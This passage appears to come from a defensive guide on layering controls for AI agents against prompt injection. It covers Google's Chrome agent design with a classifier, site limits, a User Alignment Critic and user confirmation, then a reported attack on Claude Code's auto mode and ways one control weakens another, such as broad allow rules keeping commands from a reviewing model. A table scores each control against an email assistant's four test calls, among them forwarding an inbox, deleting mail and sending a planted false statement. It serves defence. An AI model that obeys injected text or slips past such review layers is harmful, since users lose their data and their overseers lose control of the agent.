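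Later in August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) passed on a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack on this same combination. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time, and that auto mode sometimes blocked the agent's own clean-up. Willison later added that the attack isn't classic prompt injection, since the agent doesn't follow planted instructions.

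### How Google layers its controls in Chrome

Google's browser agent, which can shop or fill in forms for a user, combines nearly all the controls described so far. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out the design:

1. Training and spotlighting make the planning model less likely to obey text on a web page. A classifier also checks every page for planted instructions and can stop actions based on a page it flags.
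2. A separate function decides which sites are relevant to the task. The agent may read some of them and may click or type only on others. Ordinary code also restricts any web address that the model writes to known public ones.
3. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planning model has to find another way, and after repeated failures control can go back to the user.
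4. The user confirms before the agent opens a banking or medical site on Google's list, or signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the step over.

The stages use different information, which should reduce the number of attacks that all of them miss. Text on a page that misleads the planning model can't reach the critic directly, and the list of sensitive sites doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Stages 2 and 3 probably overlap the most in what they miss. A variant of the critic also decides whether the agent may visit a new site, so the same misunderstanding of the task could lead to approval of both the wrong site and the wrong action.

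Google built this in stages. The first version tracked only the sites on which the agent could act and had no separate list for reading. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described the critic, the limits on sites and human approval as the three pillars of the design, with approval required for steps such as financial transactions and mass emails. Neither account gives a miss rate for any single layer or for the whole system.

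### How one layer weakens another

Adding one control can raise another's miss rate. For example, if a broad allow rule written to avoid approval prompts approves every Python command, a reviewing model added later never receives those commands. Auto mode suspends such rules for this reason, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them is bound to be incomplete. A developer's own approval function can be bypassed in the same way, so Anthropic's agent toolkit prints a warning when earlier settings would approve calls before the function checks them.

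People may also check less carefully when a machine has checked first, though the evidence for this from Yan's experiment and the survey by Salerno and colleagues is weak. If they do, a person who reviews after a model will have a higher miss rate than the one measured when they worked alone.

Attempts to save effort can make one layer depend on another without anyone noticing. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, one design combined weaker fixed rules with a person who reviewed every call to a dangerous tool. A second version reduced the reviewer's work by sending most of those calls for review only if a label showed that the session had read untrusted text. While the labels worked, severe harm occurred at about the same rate in both versions, in 1.7% and 1.5% of episodes. When the labels failed completely, the rate stayed at 1.7% in the first version but rose to 7.7% in the second.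 A developer can find such dependencies by switching off each layer in turn and testing what the others still stop.

### The four test calls together

With the controls combined, two of the email assistant's four test calls never reach the user. Task permissions block the call to forward the inbox, and the labels would still block it if the permissions were too broad. The tool list blocks the call to tidy the inbox.

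Sharing the contract with the wrong Anna is a joint failure like the ones Knight and Leveson found. The user wrote only "Anna" and nothing in the call shows which one she meant, so most of the controls miss the error for the same reason. Another reviewing model wouldn't help, but a list of permitted readers on the contract would, as would an approval prompt that shows both addresses.

The false statement is the hardest to stop without making the user review too many replies. A label can show that the reply draws on a stranger's text, but so do most replies to email, and the user won't read them all. A reviewing model could pick out the replies that claim she has made a decision, such as approving an invoice, and send only those to her. The protection then depends on the model selecting the right message and on her reading it to the end.

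The table shows what each control does with the four calls when it works alone.

| Control | Forwarded inbox | Wrong Anna | Tidied inbox | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Probably refused | Refused if she checks the full address | Refused if the prompt comes first and says "delete" | Refused if she reads the whole message |
| Reviewing model | Probably blocked | Probably runs | Probably blocked | May be blocked |
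| Tool list | Runs | Runs | Denied | Runs |
| Recipient allowlist | Needs approval | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Task permissions | Denied | Needs approval | Depends on how the policy interprets "tidy" | Depends on the request |
| Detection, marking and training | Probably stopped | Runs | Runs | May be stopped |
| Labels: trusted action | Denied | Runs | Depends on what the assistant has read | Depends on the request |
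| Labels: permitted flow | Denied | Denied if she isn't a permitted reader | Runs | Depends on who may read the planted message |
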